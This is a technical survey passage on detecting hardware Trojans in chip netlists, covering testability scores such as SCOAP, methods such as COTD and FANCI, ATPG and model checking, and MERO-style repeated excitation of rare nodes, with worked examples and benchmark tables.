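The score of 63 is the sum of 32 inputs to set and 31 gates to pass through. It measures the effort for a tester who knows which inputs matter and can set 32 of them to 1 almost as easily as four. It greatly understates the difficulty for a tester who applies random vectors. The score also depends on how the designer builds the function. A single 32-input AND gate would score 33, although its output is 1 just as rarely.

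In the 32-input tree, each circuit input has a CC1 of 1 and an observability score (CO) of 62, since a change there is visible only if the other 31 inputs are all 1. A node that combines four inputs has a CC1 of 7 and a CO of 56, and the final output has a CC1 of 63 and a CO of 0. The two scores add up to 63 at every node, because setting any node to 1 and making it visible requires all 32 inputs to be 1. In a wide trigger, the first gates are therefore hard to observe and the last ones are hard to control.

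### Nodes that share inputs

SCOAP adds the scores of a gate's inputs as if the inputs were independent, which can fail badly. In a gate that computes x AND NOT x, setting x to 1 scores 1 and setting its inverse to 1 scores 2, so the output's CC1 is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, even though no input can set the output to 1. A three-input AND gate has the same CC1, but one random vector in eight sets its output to 1.

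Shared inputs can also make a node look harder to set than it is. In the earlier example, each of four nodes combined its own input with a node M that is 1 only when seven inputs are all 1. If the circuit uses two-input AND gates, M scores 13 and each of the four nodes scores 15. A trigger that requires all four to be 1 scores 4 × 15 + 3 = 63, because the calculation includes M's score four times. The 32-input tree also scores 63, yet this trigger occurs once in 2,048 random vectors.

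*Good Controllability and Observability Do Not Guarantee Good Testability* (1983) pointed out that low scores for both measures don't guarantee that a fault is detectable, as in the earlier case of a trigger that blocks its own error. If a node T computes b AND c, and the circuit's output is T AND NOT b, then T has a CC1 of 3 and a CO of 3. Both scores are low, but no test vector can reveal that T is stuck at 0.

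### Probability rules and simulation counts

Probability-based estimates and simulation both address SCOAP's linear scale. Probability-based measures propagate the chance of a 1 through the netlist, multiplying at an AND gate where SCOAP adds. *Testability Measures*, a set of university lecture notes, traces them from work by Parker and McCluskey in 1975 to the programs COP (1984) and PREDICT (1985). The simple version relies on this product rule, which fails when signals share inputs. PREDICT uses conditional probabilities to get exact values, but its running time grows exponentially on some circuits. Simulation also accounts for shared inputs.

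Here is how the three approaches rate the circuits above:

| Condition | True probability | SCOAP score | Product-rule probability | Expected count in 100,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs all 1 | 1/16 | 7 | 1/16 | 6,250 |
| 32 inputs all 1 | 2⁻³² | 63 | 2⁻³² | 0.00002 |
| x AND NOT x | 0 | 4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Four nodes that share M | 1/2,048 | 63 | 2⁻³² | 49 |

Simulation gives the best estimate for the last condition, with a typical sampling error of about 14%, but it can't distinguish the second condition from the third. SCOAP and the product rule rank very rare nodes, but the ranking can be wrong wherever inputs are shared.

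SCOAP is attractive because its running time grows linearly with the size of the netlist. Popryho and colleagues measured this time in 2025 while choosing locations for the Trojan-like patterns in their industrial-scale netlists. SCOAP took 4.5 minutes on a design with 120,000 nodes and 735,000 connections, and 16.2 minutes on one with 367,000 nodes and 2.24 million connections. The time rose slightly faster than the number of connections, increasing by a factor of 3.6 while the connections increased by a factor of 3.0. At the slower of the two rates, a netlist with 100 million connections would take about 12 hours. Simulating 100,000 vectors on the 367,000-node design requires computing about 37 billion node values, compared with 1.1 million SCOAP scores.

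Popryho and colleagues combine the three scores into one number, which they call rarity:

$$R = \max(CC0, CC1) + \alpha \, CO$$

They set the weight α between 0.5 and 1. A high R doesn't always mean that a node seldom takes one of its values. With α = 1, every node in the 32-input tree has R = 63, including the circuit inputs, which are 1 half the time and are merely hard to observe. Some learned search methods still use SCOAP scores to choose their targets because the scores take so little computation.

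In *Analytical Estimation and Localization of Hardware Trojan Vulnerability in RTL Designs*, Islam, Sah and Katkoori (2020) use the mean, spread and correlation of the numbers entering an adder or multiplier to estimate how many nodes rarely switch, without simulating the circuit. On six adder and four multiplier designs, the average error against simulation was below 2%, and each estimate took less than a minute.

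Their model also shows how much rarity depends on the data. If successive numbers follow a normal distribution around zero and have correlation ρ, the sign bit changes with probability

$$\alpha_{\text{sign}} = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \rho$$

The sign bit changes half the time when successive numbers are independent, but only 4.5% of the time when their correlation is 0.99, as in a slowly varying signal. Random vectors would therefore make the sign bit look much more active than it is when the circuit processes such a signal. The SCOAP score is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the data.

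### Flagging suspect nodes without activating them

When the Trojan is already in the netlist, these scores can point to a node whose rare value has never occurred. The 128-bit comparison in AES-T700, which random testing has practically no chance of activating, has a score of 319: 64 for its inverters, 128 for its inputs and 127 for its AND gates. A program can compute this score in one pass through the netlist.

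COTD, a detection method from 2017, automates this kind of search and needs no golden reference. Salmani, in *COTD*, first combines each node's two controllability scores into

$$CC = \sqrt{CC0^2 + CC1^2}$$

and treats the pair (CC, CO) as a point on a plane. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into three groups, each gathered around its own centre. Salmani expects the genuine nodes to form one group, with low values of both scores, and the Trojan nodes to fall into the groups with high CC or high CO. The AND tree explains why both kinds appear in a wide trigger.

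In Trojan-infected circuits from Trust-Hub, the largest distance of a genuine node from the origin ranged from 12 to 101, depending on the circuit, while every Trojan node was above 254. Salmani reports no false alarms and no missed Trojans, and each analysis took a fraction of a minute. The tests included Trojans that other researchers had designed to escape earlier netlist checks, and some that are always active. A script of about 100 lines then traced the flagged gates back to the trigger's inputs and the payload's target.

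The k-means algorithm produces three groups for any netlist, including a clean one, so detecting a Trojan depends on how far apart the groups are. The average distance between groups was 286.85 in the infected circuits and 18.45 in seven clean ones. Individual distances in the clean circuits ranged from 3.42 to 45.87, so the right cut-off for an unfamiliar design isn't obvious.

One Trust-Hub Trojan, s35932-T200, had scores only slightly higher than the genuine nodes. It activated 42 times in 4,261 clock cycles, so an ordinary test should detect it. Salmani argues that any Trojan whose nodes all score like genuine ones will show activity during testing. The linear scale of the scores weakens this argument. An AND tree over 48 circuit inputs scores 95, which is within the range of genuine nodes in some of the circuits, but at a million random vectors per second it would take 27 years to reach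 a 95% chance of activating it.

Legitimate logic can also have high scores. A circuit that checks whether two 128-bit numbers are equal compares them bit by bit and combines the 128 results. With two-input gates, a match scores 128 × 3 + 127 = 511, far above the lowest Trojan score in Salmani's experiments. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, say that COTD raises many false alarms on designs with legitimate logic that is hard to control, such as test circuitry and the gates that switch off a clock to save power. They didn't run COTD in their comparison, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

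Their alternative ranks nodes by how unusual their connections are and leaves an analyst to inspect the top of the list. On a design with 9.87 million nodes, the top 10% contained 90% of the 171 Trojan nodes. That is a good ranking, but the analyst would still have to inspect nearly a million nodes to cover that 10%.

FANCI, which Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan presented in 2013, looks for inputs that almost never affect a node. For each input to a piece of logic, it calculates a control value, the fraction of cases in which flipping that input alone changes the output. In a four-input AND, flipping one input changes the output only when the other three are all 1, so its control value is 1/8. With 32 inputs, it is 2⁻³¹. The control value falls exponentially with the number of inputs, as the activation probability does, so a wide trigger stands out more clearly than under SCOAP.

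Checking every case would take too long for a node with many inputs, so FANCI samples a fixed number of cases. The sample doesn't need to include the trigger value, because an input is already suspicious if flipping it changes nothing in any sampled case. FANCI then combines each node's control values, for example by averaging them, and flags nodes with suspiciously low results.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods for Malicious Circuit Identification* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that tested FANCI. Research groups hid Trojans in designs of their own choice, and FANCI's developers had about three days to find them. The tool flagged all the Trojans that activate rarely but missed most of those that activate often. The developers expected this and recommend using ordinary functional testing alongside FANCI.

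The flagged nodes also included legitimate logic that is rarely active, and the developers spent about an hour per design examining the results by hand. Running time grew roughly in proportion to design size, but some modules would have needed more than the three days, so the team analysed them only in part. Salmani cites later work in which carefully designed Trojans escaped earlier netlist methods, including FANCI.

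### Adding test points

Designers can improve a node's scores by adding test points, which give a tester direct access to the node. *Design for Testability* describes two kinds. An observation point copies the node's value into an extra flip-flop, and the tester shifts that value out along with those from other observation points. A control point puts a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of two signals, into the wire. In normal operation the multiplexer passes on the original signal, and in test mode it passes on a bit that the tester loaded into an extra flip-flop.

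If each of the two wires entering the last gate of the earlier 32-input AND tree has a control point and an observation point, the tester can set those wires directly. The last gate's score for a 1 then drops from 63 to 3, leaving aside the multiplexers. The tester can also use the observation points to check each 16-input half on its own. A random vector sets a given half's output to 1 with probability 1/65,536, so about 200,000 vectors give a 95% chance of doing so at least once. Without test points, it would take about 13 billion vectors to have the same chance of setting the whole tree's output to 1.

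A control point on a trigger node helps only if the Trojan is connected after the multiplexer. A Trojan connected before the multiplexer still receives the original signal, which takes its rare value no more often than it did without the control point. Observation points don't have this weakness, but they help only with propagation, and only if the error passes through the chosen node.

Each test point requires a flip-flop and a multiplexer, and a control point also delays the signal in normal operation. Adding 1,000 of these flip-flops to a scan chain that already has 1,000 doubles the time to load each vector. Designers therefore have to choose a few good locations. In 1985, *Automatic Design for Testability Via Testability Measures* proposed automating such design changes. It uses a measure called sensitivity, which estimates how much the testability of the whole circuit improves when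 a given set of nodes becomes easier to control and observe.

### Rewriting logic to remove rare nodes

Another approach is to build the same function with fewer rare nodes. Jayasena and Mishra give the example

$$AC + A\bar{B}\bar{C} + ABC = AC + A\bar{B}$$

On the left, the second and third terms each require three inputs to have particular values, so each is 1 with probability 1/8. On the right, each of the two terms is 1 with probability 1/4. Both sides give the same output for every input, but the right side has no node with a probability of 1/8 for an attacker to find.

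The choice of component also matters. Jayasena and Mishra compared six kinds of 64-bit adder, all of which produce the same sums, and looked at the 100 rarest nodes in each. The carry-lookahead adder did much worse than the others, which they traced to paths made only of NAND gates (AND gates with an inverted output). They also built two versions of an arithmetic unit with different adders and tested both for randomly inserted Trojans. Trojan coverage differed greatly between the two.

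They also had a synthesis program build five larger designs at different levels of effort to save area. This table compares the smallest version of each design with the largest:

| Design | Less area | Fewer nodes with rareness below 0.1 | Less time to generate MERO vectors | Less time for Lyu and Mishra's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory with error correction | 10.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% | 23% |
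| Small processor | 4.8% | 3.4% | 7.2% | 19.8% |
| Network router | 7.3% | 6.1% | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| AES encryption | 5.2% | 11.8% | 5.8% | 17.9% |
| Digital signatures | 12.1% | 9.7% | 13.6% | 28.4% |

The area savings are useful in themselves, and on the signature design the smaller version also gave both test-generation methods higher Trojan coverage. However, the comparison does not include speed, and a design that shares or simplifies hardware to save area may run more slowly. The evidence for a general link between area and rarity is also thin, because the strong correlations that Jayasena and Mishra report rest on only three versions of each design.

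An earlier technique had much higher overhead. It adds gates controlled by a secret key so that rare nodes change value more often. According to Jayasena and Mishra, it increased area by 32% and power by 9%, with a performance overhead of 56%, and its developers had applied it only to circuits of fewer than 4,000 gates.

Removing a small share of the rare nodes eliminates a larger share of the possible triggers. Cutting rare nodes by 9.7%, as in the signature design, reduces the number of four-node sets by about a third and eight-node sets by more than half. But an attacker needs only one set, and a design with 903 rare nodes instead of 1,000 still has about 10¹⁹ sets of eight. Rewriting also can't remove a rare value that the function requires, such as a match between two 128-bit numbers.

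## Automatic test pattern generation and why fault tests miss Trojans

Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) computes inputs that reach a given node, whereas controllability and observability scores only estimate how hard the node is to reach. Chip makers use ATPG to find manufacturing defects. For each defect on a list, an ATPG program looks for a test vector that makes a chip with that defect give a different output from a good one.

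### The stuck-at fault model

The list usually consists of stuck-at faults. A node stuck at 0 carries a 0 whatever the inputs are, and a node stuck at 1 carries a 1. Real defects, such as broken wires and short circuits, don't all behave like this, but the model gives a finite list that a program can work through. Zhou, Guin and Agrawal, in *Modeling and Test Generation for Combinational Hardware Trojans*, count one fault site for each circuit input, each gate output and each branch of a wire that feeds several gates. Each site has two possible faults, and a test for one of them assumes that the rest of the circuit is fault-free, so the list grows only in proportion to the circuit's size.

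Fault coverage is the share of all listed faults that a set of vectors detects. Test coverage excludes faults that no input can reveal, so it can reach 100% when fault coverage can't.

### Finding a test for one fault

Take a circuit with inputs a, b, c and d, output y, and five gates:

| Node | Function |
|---|---|
| n₁ | a AND b |
| n₂ | NOT b |
| n₃ | n₂ OR c |
| n₄ | n₁ AND n₃ |
| y | n₄ OR d |

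Suppose the target fault is n₁ stuck at 0. The program first excites the fault by choosing inputs that set n₁ to 1 in a good circuit, which requires a = 1 and b = 1. The good and faulty circuits now differ at n₁.

Next, the difference has to propagate to y. It passes the AND gate at n₄ only if n₃ = 1, and the OR gate at y only if d = 0. The program can set d directly because it is an input, but n₃ is an internal node, so the program has to justify its value by working back to the inputs. Either n₂ = 1 or c = 1 gives n₃ = 1. If the program tries n₂ = 1 first, it needs b = 0, which conflicts with the earlier choice of b = 1. It then backtracks, undoing the last choice and trying the alternative, c = 1, which causes no conflict. The test vector is a = 1, b = 1, c = 1, d = 0, for which a good circuit outputs 1 and the faulty one outputs 0.

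Some faults have no test. To reveal that n₂ is stuck at 0, the program needs b = 0 to excite the fault, and c = 0 and n₁ = 1 to propagate it. But n₁ = 1 requires b = 1. With no other choices left to try, the program has proved that the fault is untestable. In this circuit, n₄ is 1 exactly when a, b and c are all 1, whether or not n₂ is stuck at 0.

With four inputs, five gates and two branches of b, the circuit has 11 fault sites and 22 faults. The vector for n₁ also detects seven other faults, which the program can find by simulation and strike off the list. Five vectors detect all 20 testable faults:

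| Test vector (a, b, c, d in order) | Correct y |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1 |
| 0110 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 |
| 1100 | 0 |
| 0001 | 1 |

Test coverage is then 100% and fault coverage 91%.

### From the D-algorithm to satisfiability solvers

The D-algorithm, which Roth published in 1966, was the first practical program of this kind. It writes D for a signal that is 1 in the good circuit and 0 in the faulty one, and moves the D towards an output while choosing values at internal gates. Goel's PODEM (1981) chooses values only at the circuit's inputs and recomputes the internal values after each choice. In the example, PODEM would compute n₂ = 0 as soon as it had set b to 1, so it would never try n₂ = 1. Industrial tools still build on PODEM and its successor FAN. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InF-ATPG*, trained a program to make PODEM's choices, which cut backtracks by 55% on average on circuits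 of up to 19,768 gates.

Larrabee introduced a different approach, which turns the problem into a logical formula. The formula describes a good copy and a faulty copy of the circuit with the same inputs and requires at least one pair of outputs to differ. Each gate contributes a few conditions. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, they are

$$(\lnot g \lor a) \land (\lnot g \lor b) \land (g \lor \lnot a \lor \lnot b)$$

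A satisfiability solver then either finds an input that meets all the conditions or proves that none exists.

### Hard in the worst case, usually easy in practice

Ibarra and Sahni (1975) proved in *Polynomially Complete Fault Detection Problems* that deciding whether a single fault is detectable is NP-complete, even in a circuit without memory. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size, and one that did would also give fast solutions to the travelling salesman problem and many others.

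Test generation is nevertheless easy for most faults in real circuits. *Why is ATPG easy?* (Prasad, Chong and Keutzer, 1999) reports results from running a satisfiability-based tool on 11,000 faults from public benchmarks. The tool solved over 90% of them in less than a hundredth of a second each, and the time for the rest grew roughly with the cube of the problem's size.

They explain this by how the circuits are wired. Imagine all the gates in a row, ordered so that few wires pass over any gap between neighbours. The largest number of wires over a gap, in the best possible order, is the circuit's cut-width W. For a circuit with n signals, in which each gate feeds at most k others, a simple search takes a time of at most about

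$$n \cdot 2^{2kW}$$

So the time grows exponentially with the cut-width W, not with the number of gates n. If W grows only with the logarithm of n, the time grows as a power of n. Prasad and colleagues argue that a large class of practical circuits has cut-widths this small.

Industrial tools also avoid unnecessary searching. *On Acceleration of SAT-Based ATPG for Industrial Designs* (Drechsler, Eggersglüß and colleagues, 2008) describes a flow at the chip maker NXP that starts with random vectors to detect the easy faults. A FAN-like search then runs briefly on each remaining fault, and a satisfiability solver handles those the search couldn't settle. The solver did well on untestable faults, where it has to prove that no vector can detect them.

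A search can therefore end with a test, with a proof that no test exists, or with neither because the program reached its time limit. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the last outcome in a block of 445,757 gates from an open design for a neural-network accelerator. A commercial tool initially left only 1,171 of the block's 2.3 million stuck-at faults undetected, and at its highest effort it found tests for 582 of those. A new method found tests for more than 800, about 40% of which the tool had missed, so the tool's failure to find tests for those faults did not prove that none existed.

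### The argument from fault coverage

A production test that detects more than 99% of stuck-at faults may look like good evidence against Trojans. As a series of premises, the argument runs:

1. The vectors detect every testable stuck-at fault in the netlist.
2. A Trojan with a visible payload changes the outputs for some inputs, as a fault does.
3. Vectors that detect every testable stuck-at fault also detect any other change to the circuit's outputs.
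4. Therefore, a chip that passes the test contains no Trojan with a visible payload.

The first two premises can both be true, but it is wrong to assume that vectors made for stuck-at faults also detect every other change.

The five-gate circuit shows this. Suppose an attacker adds an AND gate that outputs 1 when a and d are both 1, and an exclusive-OR gate that then flips y. Three of the five test vectors set a to 1 and one sets d to 1, but none sets both. The chip passes a test with 100% test coverage, although its output is wrong for four of the 16 possible inputs.

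The fault list comes from the clean netlist, so it doesn't include faults on the attacker's AND gate. If it did, the test for that gate's output stuck at 0 would need a = 1 and d = 1, and would expose the Trojan.

The list also treats nodes one at a time. A test for a node stuck at 0 has to set it to 1, and a test for a node stuck at 1 has to set it to 0. So if every fault is testable, a complete test set will activate any trigger that depends on a single node, but it may not activate one that depends on two or more.

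An attacker who knows the production vectors can exploit this systematically, and Zhou and colleagues give a procedure for doing so. The procedure picks an input that is not among the vectors and simulates the clean circuit with it. It then looks for a set of nodes whose combination of values under this input never occurs under any production vector. That combination becomes the trigger. Finally, the procedure finds a node where a change would be visible at an output under the chosen input, and puts the payload there.

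### How many Trojans escape

Zhou and colleagues counted the Trojans that escape a complete production test in a circuit with seven gates, six inputs and 18 fault sites. Nine vectors detected every stuck-at fault. The circuit has only 64 possible input vectors, so they could check every Trojan with up to four trigger nodes. They did not restrict the triggers to rare values.

| Trigger nodes | Trojans that can change an output | Missed by the nine vectors | Share missed |
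|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | 19 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 8,097 | 1,112 | 13.7% |
| 3 | 60,905 | 17,053 | 28.0% |
| 4 | 294,538 | 120,424 | 40.9% |

A complete test sets every node to both values, so the 19 single-node Trojans must have escaped because their errors didn't propagate. Trojans with wider triggers can also escape because the test never activates them. The nine vectors are 14% of all possible inputs, a far larger share than any production test covers on a real chip.

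In 2009 Chakraborty and colleagues also tried stuck-at vectors on their sampled Trojans with rare triggers (θ = 0.2). Of their eight benchmark circuits, five have no flip-flops (names beginning with c) and three do (names beginning with s). The stuck-at vectors gave these results:

| Circuit | Trigger coverage, q = 2 | Trojan coverage, q = 2 | Trigger coverage, q = 4 | Trojan coverage, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
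| c2670 | 93.97% | 58.38% | 30.70% | 10.48% |
| c3540 | 77.87% | 52.09% | 16.07% | 8.78% |
| c5315 | 92.06% | 63.42% | 19.82% | 8.75% |
| c6288 | 55.16% | 50.32% | 3.28% | 2.92% |
| c7552 | 82.92% | 66.59% | 20.14% | 11.72% |
| s13207 | 82.41% | 73.84% | 27.78% | 27.78% |
| s15850 | 25.06% | 20.46% | 3.80% | 2.53% |
| s35932 | 87.06% | 79.99% | 35.90% | 33.97% |
| Average | 74.56% | 58.14% | 19.69% | 13.37% |

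Average trigger coverage fell from about three quarters with two trigger nodes to one fifth with four. With four nodes, the vectors exposed fewer than one Trojan in seven.

On the same Trojans, 100,000 random vectors did much better, with an average trigger coverage of 98.84% for two nodes and 88.73% for four. But that is far more vectors than a stuck-at test set usually contains. Those sets are short because ATPG tools try to detect as many faults as possible with each vector and time on test equipment costs money. On c6288, the commercial tool in Li and colleagues' experiments needed eight vectors to detect all but 999 of 14,560 faults, and 19 more when it targeted those 999. In a set of about that size, four rare values are unlikely to occur together by chance, which probably explains much of the low coverage of 3.28% in the table. Random vectors activated 99.91% of the same triggers.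 The results are good evidence that an ordinary production test misses most four-node Trojans, but not that ATPG is a poor way to generate vectors.

### Adding a condition to each fault

Zhou and colleagues also extended the fault list. Their conditional stuck-at tests must detect a fault at one node while a second node has a given value. This is the condition for exposing a Trojan triggered by the second node. A circuit with K fault sites has 2K(K − 1) such Trojans.

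In the 18-site circuit, 48 conditional tests exposed all 19 single-node Trojans that the production test had missed. But the circuit has only 64 possible input vectors, and applying the other 16 would expose every Trojan of any width. The benchmark circuit c432, with 36 inputs, is a better trial. There, 99,991 conditional tests detected 85.28% of the four-node Trojans that the production test had missed. The same number of random vectors detected 53.11%, and an N-detect set, which exercises each fault with at least N different vectors, detected 78.67%. On c880, conditional tests did only slightly better than random vectors, detecting 87.87% compared with 85.62%.

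The number of conditions grows with the square of the circuit's size. A design with a million fault sites has two trillion conditions, and they completely cover only single-node triggers.

### Asking for named values

Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) is much more useful against Trojans when the tester can specify which node values to produce. A vector that reveals a node stuck at 0 must set that node to 1, so a tester who wants a 1 can generate a stuck-at-0 test for the node. To get a 0, the tester generates a stuck-at-1 test.

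However, a stuck-at test must also propagate the fault to an output, which activation does not require. In the five-gate circuit, n₂ has no stuck-at-0 test, even though every vector with b = 0 sets it to 1. The tester can remove the extra requirement by marking the node as an output in the program's copy of the netlist.

The same method works for combinations of node values. The tester adds an AND gate to the copy, not to the chip itself, and connects it to the chosen nodes, inverting those whose required value is 0. The tester then marks the gate's output as observable. Any test for that output stuck at 0 must give all the nodes their required values at once. In the five-gate circuit, a request for n₁ = 1, n₂ = 0 and d = 1 returns a = 1, b = 1 and d = 1, with c free. A request for n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 1 returns a proof that no vector exists, because b would have to be both 1 and 0.

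Researchers use ATPG to remove impossible triggers from a sample of Trojans. Otherwise, every test set would seem to miss Trojans that nobody could activate. Chakraborty and colleagues used TetraMAX, a commercial ATPG tool from Synopsys. To reduce its running time, they sampled 10,000 Trojans instead of 100,000 for the three circuits with flip-flops. The check is sound only if the tool has proved every discarded trigger impossible. Discarding triggers because the search timed out would remove some of the hardest cases and make coverage look better than it is.

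A tester with a clean netlist doesn't know which combination of rare nodes to target, and there are too many to try them all. At a hundredth of a second each, the 318 million sets of four rare nodes in c2670 would take 37 days. For a design with 1,000 rare nodes, the sets of eight would take 7.6 billion years. Practical methods have to choose their targets or combine them. Jayasena and Mishra do this with ND-ATPG and MC-ATPG in *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*.

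### When the Trojan is already in the netlist

A tester who suspects a purchased netlist is in a better position, because the Trojan's gates are on the fault list. For example, the Trust-Hub Trojan AES-T1000 compares the cipher's 128-bit input with a fixed value, as AES-T700 does. In *Hardware Trojan Detection using ATPG and Model Checking*, Cruz, Farahmandi and colleagues report that an ATPG tool found this value in 0.02 seconds. The comparison gates determine what each input bit must be, so the tool only has to work backwards through them.

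A test can activate a Trojan without detecting it. An ATPG program calculates the expected outputs from the netlist it analyses, so if that netlist contains the Trojan, the expected outputs include the Trojan's effect and the chip passes. Zhou and colleagues point out that production tests miss design errors for the same reason. The tester needs correct outputs from an independent source, such as a golden model or the supplier's specification.

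A tester who has a trusted netlist of the same design could instead use equivalence checking, which compares the suspect netlist with the trusted one by formal proof. Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023), in *TroLL*, note that this is possible for Trojans inserted before manufacturing, because these appear in the design files. For a Trojan inserted at the foundry, the tester would first have to recover the netlist from the chip. They report that researchers had demonstrated Trojan detection this way only at feature sizes down to 20 nanometres, while the most advanced chips were at 3 nanometres.

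### Combining ATPG with model checking

ATPG works best with full scan. Designers sometimes leave flip-flops off the scan chain to save area or avoid delays, and setting those flip-flops may take a series of inputs. In the worst case, the search can grow as 9ᴺ, where N is the number of flip-flops.

A model checker can find such sequences. It explores the states that a circuit can reach and either proves that a stated property always holds or returns a counterexample. To activate a rare node, the tester has the checker try to prove that the node never takes its rare value. Any counterexample is an input sequence that drives the node to that value. But a circuit with m flip-flops on the scan chain and n off it has up to 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ states, and exploring them can exhaust the computer's memory.

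In 2018, Cruz and colleagues divided the work between a model checker and an ATPG tool. They simulated each design for millions of clock cycles to find branches of the code that never ran, and matched these to nodes in the netlist. They then replaced the scan flip-flops with free inputs, so the model checker had at most 2ⁿ states to search, where n is the number of remaining flip-flops. To turn the signal values in the model checker's counterexample into a target for the ATPG tool, they added an AND gate with a stuck-at-0 fault. The ATPG tool then computed the complete test vectors.

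They tried this on six designs with partial scan, kept the Trojans' own flip-flops off the scan chain, and measured the time to generate vectors:

| Design | Flip-flops on the scan chain | ATPG alone | Model checker alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-T1000 | 93% | 0.02 s | 85.6 s | 8.8 s |
| AES-T2000 | 91% | 0.90 s | 216.5 s | 22 s |
| RS232-T400 (serial port) | 51% | 0.24 s | 1 hour | 0.52 s |
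| RS232-T800 (serial port) | 45% | 0.06 s | 7.2 s | 0.12 s |
| Custom AES, 15 rounds | 85% | 8 hours | out of memory | 7.85 s |
| Custom AES, 20 rounds | 93% | 8 hours | out of memory | 38.3 s |

ATPG alone was fastest on the four public designs. The combination was several hundred to several thousand times faster on the two custom designs, which the researchers had built to expose the weaknesses of the separate tools. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Cruz (2017) also tested the custom designs with full scan, where ATPG alone needed 0.27 seconds. The benefit of the combination therefore depends on which flip-flops are missing from the scan chain.

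Cruz's thesis also reports that the vectors for AES-T1000 and AES-T2000 activated the Trojans without detecting them. These Trojans leak the key over several clock cycles through an extra output. The golden model doesn't have this output, so there was nothing to compare it with.

Each design had between one and five rare branches, and the whole trigger was a condition that the tools could identify. The experiments don't show how well the method would work with hundreds of rare nodes when the combination that forms the trigger is unknown. A failed search is also inconclusive. The values from the model checker may conflict with the rest of the circuit, and Cruz and colleagues state that they then can't tell whether the design contains a Trojan.

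## MERO: exciting each rare value many times

A tester who doesn't know which rare nodes an attacker chose can still make every rare node take its rare value many times, under different inputs. Each repetition is another chance for the trigger's other conditions to be met at the same time. Chakraborty and colleagues built MERO (multiple excitation of rare occurrence) on this idea, which they adapted from N-detect testing for manufacturing defects.

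### N-detect testing for defects

An N-detect test set detects every fault on the list with at least N different vectors, or with every vector that can detect it if there are fewer than N. The extra vectors are meant to catch defects that aren't on the list. Two vectors that reveal the same stuck-at fault often set the rest of the circuit differently, so the second may reveal a defect that the first missed because some further condition wasn't met. Pomeranz and Reddy, in *Definitions of the Numbers of Detections of Target Faults*, cite experiments on fabricated chips in which N-detect test sets identified all or most of the defective chips when N was large enough and the tests ran at the chip's normal speed. An existing ATPG program needs only small changes to produce these sets.

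The test set grows roughly in proportion to N, and N is usually at most 10. In *Worst-Case and Average-Case Analysis of n-Detection Test Sets*, Pomeranz and Reddy (2007) studied what such a limit misses by targeting stuck-at faults and counting how many bridging faults the vectors would also detect. A bridging fault is an unwanted connection between two wires. In their model, one of the wires flips when the two carry particular values. A Trojan with a two-node trigger behaves the same way if its payload is one of the trigger nodes.

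Their worked example has a circuit with 16 possible input vectors, numbered 0 to 15. Only vectors 6 and 7 detect a certain bridging fault, while vectors 4, 5, 6 and 7 all detect a certain stuck-at fault. A test set can detect the stuck-at fault twice, with vectors 4 and 5, and miss the bridge. A third detection has to use vector 6 or 7, so N = 3 guarantees that the set finds the bridge. In general, if $D_f$ vectors detect stuck-at fault $f$ and $B_f$ of them also detect the bridge, the smallest N that guarantees detection is

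$$N_{\min} = \min_f \,(D_f - B_f + 1)$$

where the minimum covers every stuck-at fault that shares at least one vector with the bridge.

On a small circuit called bbara, N = 1 guaranteed detection of 80.42% of the 858 bridging faults, and N = 10 guaranteed 97.55%. In seven of the circuits, even N = 100 did not guarantee detection of every bridging fault. These guarantees assume the unluckiest choice of vectors. A randomly built set can do better, but one fault had only a 4.3% probability of detection by such a set with N = 10.

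The same formula shows that MERO can make a Trojan's activation likely but cannot, in practice, guarantee it. In a circuit with 50 inputs, a rare value with probability 0.1 occurs in about 10¹⁴ of the possible vectors. If the other trigger nodes take their rare values in one of every thousand of those vectors, N would have to be about 10¹⁴ to guarantee activation.

N-detect testing also depends on which vectors count as different. In an example from Pomeranz and Reddy, a fault depends on three of five inputs, and the vectors 00000 and 00011, which differ only in the other two, both detect it. Under their stricter rule, the two vectors count as one detection, because the inputs they share are enough to reveal the fault. In the later analysis, the stricter rule improved the test sets for the circuit keyb. Of 474 bridging faults that N = 10 did not guarantee to detect, 440 had at least an 80%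 chance of detection, compared with 381 under the ordinary rule.

To trigger a Trojan, however, the tester may need to vary the inputs that don't affect one rare node, because those inputs may control the other nodes in the trigger.

### How often the whole trigger should occur

MERO replaces the list of faults with a list of rare nodes. A vector counts towards a node's total if it sets the node to its rare value, even if the effect doesn't reach an output.

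Let $p_1$ be the probability of the rare value at the rarest of the q trigger nodes, and $p_2$ to $p_q$ the probabilities at the others. In T random vectors, the rarest node takes its rare value $Tp_1$ times on average. For that average to be at least N, the tester needs

$$T = c\,\frac{N}{p_1}, \qquad c \ge 1$$

where c allows for a test longer than the minimum. If the nodes are independent, all q rare values coincide with probability $p_1p_2\cdots p_q$ in each vector. The expected number of activations is therefore

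$$S = T\,p_1p_2\cdots p_q = c\,N\,p_2p_3\cdots p_q$$

The probability $p_1$ cancels because the test is long enough to excite the rarest node N times. The remaining expression is the chance that the other q − 1 nodes take their rare values on one of those N occasions. S grows in proportion to N, but each additional trigger node multiplies S by a small probability.

The table gives the result for N = 1,000, c = 1 and nodes whose probabilities are all exactly at the threshold θ.

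| θ | q | Expected activations S | Chance of no activation | N for a 95% chance of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 8 | 0.03% | 375 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.0128 | 98.7% | 234,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 30 million |

Chakraborty and colleagues require an expected count of at least one in order to "ensure" activation, but an average of one ensures nothing. With θ = 0.1 and q = 4, the other three nodes take their rare values in one of every 1,000 vectors that excite the rarest node. The chance that all 1,000 such vectors miss is

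$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

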